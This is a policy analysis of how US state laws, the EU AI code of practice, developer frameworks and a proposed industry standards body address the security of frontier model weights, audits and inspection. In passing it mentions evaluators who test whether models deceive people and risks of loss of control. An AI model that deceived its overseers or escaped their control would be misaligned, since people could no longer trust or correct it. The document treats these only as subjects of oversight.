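California's *SB 53* (2025) imposes its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

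The Forum's brief can reasonably count as an industry-consensus best practice, since the Forum set out to document consensus approaches among its members. CoSAI's papers may fit that description better, because more organisations take part and the board holds a formal call for consensus. A developer could cite either as evidence that it takes industry practice into account. But the law doesn't require the developer to adopt the recommendations in either, or any particular security control. The developer only has to describe its approach, and an honest description of a weak approach might be enough.

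Under a different clause, a developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Suppose one developer's framework requires two administrators to approve every copy of the weights, while a rival's requires "appropriate access controls". If each lets an engineer copy the weights without approval, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that it hasn't. Specific promises are therefore riskier than vague ones, and a developer can fairly safely promise to follow a loosely worded industry document.

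The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers almost the same subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. That gives the state a better argument against a framework that merely mentions the Forum's brief. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the act, though it leaves other laws in place.

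Illinois copied California's wording and added a yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an outside auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require this to happen on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

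Illinois auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to conduct an audit, such as how to gather evidence, but they don't define good security for model weights. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that the trade group Chamber of Progress called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Chamber of Progress's criticism is partly right. Without an industry standard, an auditor can still test whether a developer kept its promises, but can't find much wrong with a developer that promised very little.

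The three laws also do little to expose thefts. They require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights counts as one in its own right only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a state copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer would probably not have to report the theft.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the main duties apply | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Since August 2025 for new models |
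| Outside practice it refers to | Standards and industry-consensus best practices | The same | The same | International standards and other relevant guidance |
| Security guidance named as an example | None | None | None | RAND's 2024 report |
| Main duty on weights | Describe and follow security practices | Describe them in detail and follow them | Describe and follow them | Set a security goal and take measures to meet it |
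| Outside check on security | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Yearly audit of compliance with the law | Regular reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the states' similar laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. However, these laws standardise only the topics a developer must cover when writing about how it protects model weights, and they let the developer decide how strong that protection should be.

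### What the European code adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is much more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

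Signatories choose a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. They then take the measures in an appendix, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The appendix includes:

- a register of every device and location where weights are stored
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption keys kept in a dedicated security chip
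- a check at least every six months of which people and software have access
- confidential computing, where appropriate
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces to the weights

A developer that followed only the Forum's brief would lack several of these measures. The brief does, however, include joint approval by two administrators, which the appendix omits.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta announced that it would not. So five of the Forum's six members have publicly accepted more detailed measures for protecting weights than the Forum has recommended. This is further evidence that secrecy isn't the main reason for the Forum's silence.

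Signatories also have to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report explains how the signatory's measures meet the security goal and how far they align with relevant standards or guidance "such as the RAND *Securing AI Model Weights* report". A paper from the Forum or CoSAI could count as relevant guidance too. The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions, so it can ask about details that a developer wouldn't publish.

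The code still leaves developers much freedom. Their security goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, but states fall under "other expected threat actors", and each signatory decides which actors to expect. Several measures apply only "as appropriate". A model is also exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open models improve, this exemption will cover more older closed models.

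### What developers cite in their own frameworks

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both relied on RAND. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend a RAND security level for each of several dangerous capabilities. In the February version, the company said it was adopting the principles behind the levels rather than RAND's specific measures. That makes a claim to follow a RAND level harder to check, because two companies can aim to stop the same attackers with very different defences.

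Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 listed guidance that the company would follow where appropriate, including RAND's report, advice from government security agencies, NIST and ISO standards, SOC 2 and CoSAI. CoSAI was then only three months old and had published none of the papers described earlier, so Anthropic was referring more to an organisation it helped to fund than to specific instructions. The Forum's brief, also about three months old, wasn't on the list.

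These are two companies out of many, but other evidence points the same way. *Closing the AI Security Gap* measures developers against RAND's levels and finds that developers' frameworks are vague about how the companies would protect higher-risk models. The non-profit evaluator METR published a template that developers can adapt for their own frameworks. METR (2025) based it mainly on the EU code, with additions from California's law and existing company policies. A company that starts from this template would follow regulators' requirements before a consortium's advice.

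The Forum's other work also weakens the claim that its brief represents a settled consensus. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges "limited consensus on what constitutes a security 'best practice'". The comment is about how well defended a target has to be before a model's ability to hack it counts as dangerous. Meta, for example, sets one of its danger thresholds at breaking into a corporate network protected by best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Still, if the Forum's members haven't agreed on what best practice means for a model's targets, a court or auditor would have reason to ask whether they have agreed on what it means for protecting their own models' weights.

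### Could an auditor check the two-administrator rule?

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that "two or more privileged administrators" cooperate on "security-critical tasks" but defines neither term, so an auditor could make little use of the text as it stands. The table shows what a testable version might look like. An auditor would need numbers, and those in the table are only illustrative.

| Question | The Forum's text | A version that an auditor could test |
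|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | "Security-critical" ones | Reading or copying unencrypted weights, giving a person a decryption key, changing access rights, raising an output limit, switching off logs |
| How many people? | Two or more | The person asking plus one approver; two approvers to copy weights to a new site |
| Who may approve? | A privileged administrator | Someone outside the requester's chain of command, using their own physical security key |
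| What do they approve? | Not specified | Named files, a destination, a reason, and access that ends within four hours |
| Any exceptions? | Not specified | One person may act in an emergency, with an immediate alert to the head of security and a review the next working day |
| What records? | General advice to log actions | Every request, approval and refusal, kept for two years where administrators can't alter them |
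| What test? | Not specified | Every three months, a tester with one administrator's login attempts each task; any success is a failure |

The Forum's wording would let three companies with different controls all claim to follow the recommendation. One could require two administrators only for changes to its firewall, and let any researcher copy the weights without anyone else's approval. Another could require approval for every copy but let administrators approve requests from their own managers, whom they might find hard to refuse. A third could apply something close to the right-hand column.

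The test should cover the bypasses that RAND warned about. A tester who only watches administrators use the approval system would miss them, so the tester should also try to copy the weights from a backup or through a direct login to the storage server.

Checking a sample of records isn't enough either. Suppose administrators carried out 500 of the listed tasks in three months, and 10 of those tasks lacked proper approval. An auditor who picked 25 at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all 10. Software that compared every use of a decryption key with the approval records would find them all, provided that both sets of records were complete.

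Such a rule is hard to write because servers load weights automatically whenever they restart, and two people can't approve each restart at a company with thousands of machines. The rule would have to let reviewed and signed software load the weights on its own, and require joint approval for any change to that software. A start-up with three administrators might also have nobody outside the requester's chain of command to approve a request. These complications may explain why the Forum kept its recommendation general, but a developer could address them by publishing its own list of tasks and exceptions.

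### What a vague common text can and can't do

There is a good case for starting with vague guidance. Competitors can agree on a general principle long before they agree on its details, and a shared list gives legislators and new companies a common vocabulary. The list can also set a minimum, because a developer would find it hard to defend storing its weights unencrypted after its main competitors had all endorsed encryption.

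California's SB 53 shows that a voluntary practice can become compulsory within a few years. The California Legislature found that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough, so it made frameworks compulsory for large developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes going further by letting federal agencies turn practices that emerge from industry commitments into enforceable standards.

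A weak text could become the accepted measure of good security, because the companies that a law is meant to control have a large say in what counts as "industry-consensus". A developer that has no cap on outgoing data and lets one person copy the weights could then cite the Forum's brief to show that it follows best practice. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, courts can reject that argument in a negligence case, but the ruling is much less help to an attorney general whose case depends on showing that a developer broke its own framework.

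So far, the brief has probably done more good than harm, because hardly anyone relies on it as a legal standard. That could change when Illinois auditors start work in 2028 and need something to compare developers' frameworks with. New York could act sooner. Its law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider additional publication requirements. It could, for example, require each developer to state which tasks need two administrators, who may approve them and how often someone tests the rule.

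## Could an industry standards body set and enforce security rules for frontier developers?

It could, but only if developers had to join and had to let inspectors in. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and press reports suggest that they have not settled either point. SAFA would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and approving auditors. Those standards could give the Illinois auditors something to measure developers against in 2028, but it is much less certain that SAFA would cover the protection of model weights.

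### How the plan developed

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who welcomed the idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

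The government was interested at first. Bloomberg reported within three days that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But a draft executive order stalled. The fullest public account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which retells a story from the American news site The Information. It attributes the delay to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, and says the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

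The talks became public in September. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that they had started before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, and OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies had already been working together for several weeks and that collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

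By late September the body had a provisional name, SAFA, and was due to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The companies now planned to launch it without government oversight, and they hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the White House on AI until June, though the working group had reportedly not yet approached everyone on its list. There is no public sign that SAFA has since launched or published any rules.

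On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies instead. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that signatories agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering making the terms binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Meta signed the accord. Zuckerberg would apparently accept outside audits, but not a standards body designed by three of his competitors. Basu (2026) was less impressed, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

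### Do any of the proposals cover model weights?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that companies developing advanced models must have strong security standards that protect their weights. It also calls for them to carry out regular penetration tests and work with the government against major attackers. The essay proposes regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. So an agency could apparently require a developer to guard its weights, but couldn't block a model just because it was easy to steal.

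Amodei's later essays focus on slowing the technology down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for external evaluators inside each company, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. None of these is specifically about security, although an audit could include it.

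On 21 September, OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to make safety evaluations less fragmented. Hassabis's proposal also centres on testing models before release. Such a test can show that a model would help someone build a weapon, but not how securely the model's weights are stored.

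SAFA is harder to classify. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that it would turn developers' earlier voluntary commitments on safety and security into practical standards. Those commitments include the promise to the White House to protect unreleased weights, about which companies disclosed less than about any other commitment. SAFA could therefore write a testable rule on joint approval, which the Frontier Model Forum has not done, but nobody has announced that SAFA will.

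### One rule under four kinds of body

Suppose a standards body wants every frontier developer to cap how much data can leave the servers that hold its model weights, and one developer refuses because the cap would slow its research. What happens to that developer depends on how the body is designed.

| | Advisory club | Certifier | Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
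| Example | Frontier Model Forum | PCI Security Standards Council, for its assessors | FINRA | FAA |
| Who writes the rule? | Members | The certifier, usually with industry | The organisation, with a government agency's approval | Legislators and an agency |
| Who inspects D? | Nobody | An approved auditor, usually one that D pays | The organisation's own staff | The agency, or testers it authorises |
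| Who can punish D? | Nobody | The certifier, by withdrawing its approval | The organisation, with a right of appeal | The agency and the courts |
| What if D stays out? | It loses little | It has no certificate to show customers | It can't legally do the regulated business | It can't stay out while it does business in the country |

A certificate would put pressure on D only if somebody D needed insisted on one, and most business customers have little reason to.

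FINRA has much more power. It writes and enforces rules, licenses people in the industry and funds itself through member fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The SEC has to approve most of its rules. A brokerage that breaks FINRA's rules can face a fine, suspension or expulsion, and can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. This works because federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. Congress gave NERC, the electricity body, a similar combination of industry expertise and government backing.

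The government's role also protects members from the organisation. In 2024, a federal appeals court said in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could shut a company out of the market would probably need a similar check.

SAFA's founders have used FINRA as a model, but the body they reportedly plan would be closer to a certifier. No government agency would oversee it, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers "have not been set out". Members could sign a contract allowing SAFA to fine them, which would give it a stronger enforcement power than any the Forum has. But a developer could refuse to sign, and if the members tried to force it by cutting off its computing power, they would face antitrust problems.

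A state could later make SAFA's standards binding by writing them into law, as Nevada did with the card standard, or an Illinois auditor could start using them voluntarily. This would be quicker than building a new agency. It would also give three companies a great deal of influence over the law, so who votes on SAFA's rules should be settled before anyone relies on them.

Amodei preferred direct regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his plan, in which a federal agency could block releases from its first day, with Hassabis's body, which would start with voluntary participation. Amodei would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects, so the two designs could end up fairly similar. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by November California was considering independent monitors inside AI companies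 and emergency shutdowns. A government agency would have classified intelligence about attackers that private bodies lack.

### What an inspector would have to see

Inspection is the hard part of any of these designs. To test how well a model's weights are protected, an inspector needs to know how the defences work and where they are weak, which is also what a thief would want to know. Testing a model for dangerous abilities mostly avoids this problem, because inspectors can do most of it by asking the model questions.

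Careful methods can reduce the conflict. The examples below are illustrative.

| What the inspector checks | What full access would reveal to a thief | A safer way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The cap on outgoing data | Which connections have no cap | Try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights |
| Joint approval for copying | Which employees can approve a copy | Run the comparison of keys and approvals on the developer's machines, with numbers in place of names |
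| Alarms for unusual access | How much an account can copy unnoticed | Stage a theft without seeing the alarm rules, and record whether anyone responds |
| Vetting of staff | Who has debts or foreign ties | Read a random sample of files on the premises and take away only totals |

None of these checks requires a readable copy of the weights. But staged attacks miss some weaknesses. A developer might block all ten routes a tester tries and still have an eleventh open, and the quickest way to find it is to study the network plan. A serious inspection probably needs some inspectors who can see everything, subject to the same vetting and device rules as the developer's own security staff.

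The results are also sensitive, because a public report that D had failed would show a state attacker which company to try first. The body could give a regulator the details immediately and publish a summary after D had fixed the fault, with a deadline so that D couldn't delay publication indefinitely. NERC went further and stopped publishing violations of its security standards.

Inspectors would be targets for attackers because of the files they hold on developers. Suppose six developers each use a different inspector, and each inspector has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing its files to an attacker. The chance that at least one developer's file leaks in a given year is about 11 per cent. If all six share one inspector with the same level of risk, that chance falls to 2 per cent, but a leak would expose all six developers at once. The expected number of leaked files is 0.12 a year in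 both cases. A shared inspector could afford better security than six small ones, but it would also attract more determined attackers.

Hassabis's 30-day review raises a worse version of the same problem if "sharing" a model means handing over its weights. The standards body would hold several companies' best unreleased models in one place, so it would need at least the security it demanded of its members. Testing the models on the developers' own machines avoids this, but testers then have to trust the developer to provide the real model and tools that give accurate results.

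### The evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders now have unusually deep access to frontier developers. Amodei modelled his September commitment on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

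This work seems to be mainly about models rather than preventing theft. Amodei described the evaluators' job as verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and training processes (whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended). Anthropic has made commitments about security, so METR could in principle check those too. But METR is best known for measuring what AI systems can do, Apollo for testing whether they deceive people, and Transluce and Goodfire for studying how they work inside. None of the four specialises in testing security by trying to break into companies' systems, so they probably would not be the main check on whether any developer's weights are secure.

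The arrangement is still a useful precedent. A person who is there all year is harder to fool than an auditor who comes once, and Verizon's figures on card security showed how quickly companies can fall out of compliance between yearly checks. Anthropic has also given up some control over what outsiders publish about it, which companies often claim they can't do. A developer could add an embedded security tester on similar terms.

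However, every embedded evaluator is another insider whom a spy could try to bribe or trick. Six METR employees would be as easy to target as six Anthropic employees, and perhaps easier if METR's laptops are less well protected. Evaluators who study a model's behaviour shouldn't need permission to copy its weights. Since both companies accepted these evaluators voluntarily, later managers could presumably remove them.

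### Would the biggest companies write the rules for themselves?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that people disagree about who should write them, who may take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race that his company is currently winning (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

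These critics have interests too, since Cohere competes with the three companies and Sacks belongs to an administration that has resisted regulation, but that doesn't make them wrong. Security has high fixed costs, so a strict rule would burden small companies most. Controls that cost $50 million a year would take up 0.5 per cent of a developer's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, and 10 per cent if it were $500 million.

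For protecting weights, though, capture seems more likely to produce weak rules than strict ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow the rules, and defences against states would slow their research. Left to themselves, large developers tend to describe what they already do, as the Forum's 2024 brief shows. According to 李, a former participant in the Forum's work raised a related doubt, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

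Lehane answers the general objection by noting that airlines and aircraft makers have cooperated on safety for decades, but they have done so under FAA oversight. Hassabis's original design answers Gomez better than SAFA does, because an agency could reject rules that mainly hurt competitors. NERC's practice of voting in separate segments would also help, as would a threshold based on what a model can do, so that a start-up with an ordinary model wouldn't have to meet the strictest security requirements. SAFA's founders haven't announced who may join or vote, so they have yet to answer Gomez's question about participation.

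### Developers that publish their weights or work abroad

李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of evaluations, but that its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that open developers would have little part in writing standards that might eventually bind them.

The effect on open developers depends on the rule. A requirement to keep weights secret does not burden them after release, though it might reasonably apply before then, while a developer is testing the model and deciding whether to publish it. The main threat to open developers comes from rules about release. For example, if a certificate required a company to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no open model could qualify, and a government that bought only certified models would exclude them all. A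 sensible standard would certify the protection of weights separately from everything else.

No American industry body could force a Chinese developer to join. This is a strong objection to an agreement to slow down, since companies that stayed out could catch up, but a much weaker one to security rules. A cap on outgoing data at Anthropic makes its weights harder to steal whatever Moonshot does, and American developers might want such a cap more if they thought a theft would benefit foreign rivals. Foreign developers' absence would matter more if one of them had an equally capable secret model with poor protection, because criminals or another state could steal that model instead.

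Law can reach some foreign companies that a voluntary body can't. By 1 September, the European Commission had sent more than 30 AI companies information requests on subjects including security, according to Mills. American legislators could likewise require any company selling frontier AI in the United States to belong to a supervised body. That would give foreign companies with American customers a reason to accept inspection. Inspectors would still need permission to enter data centres in another country, though, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to grant it.
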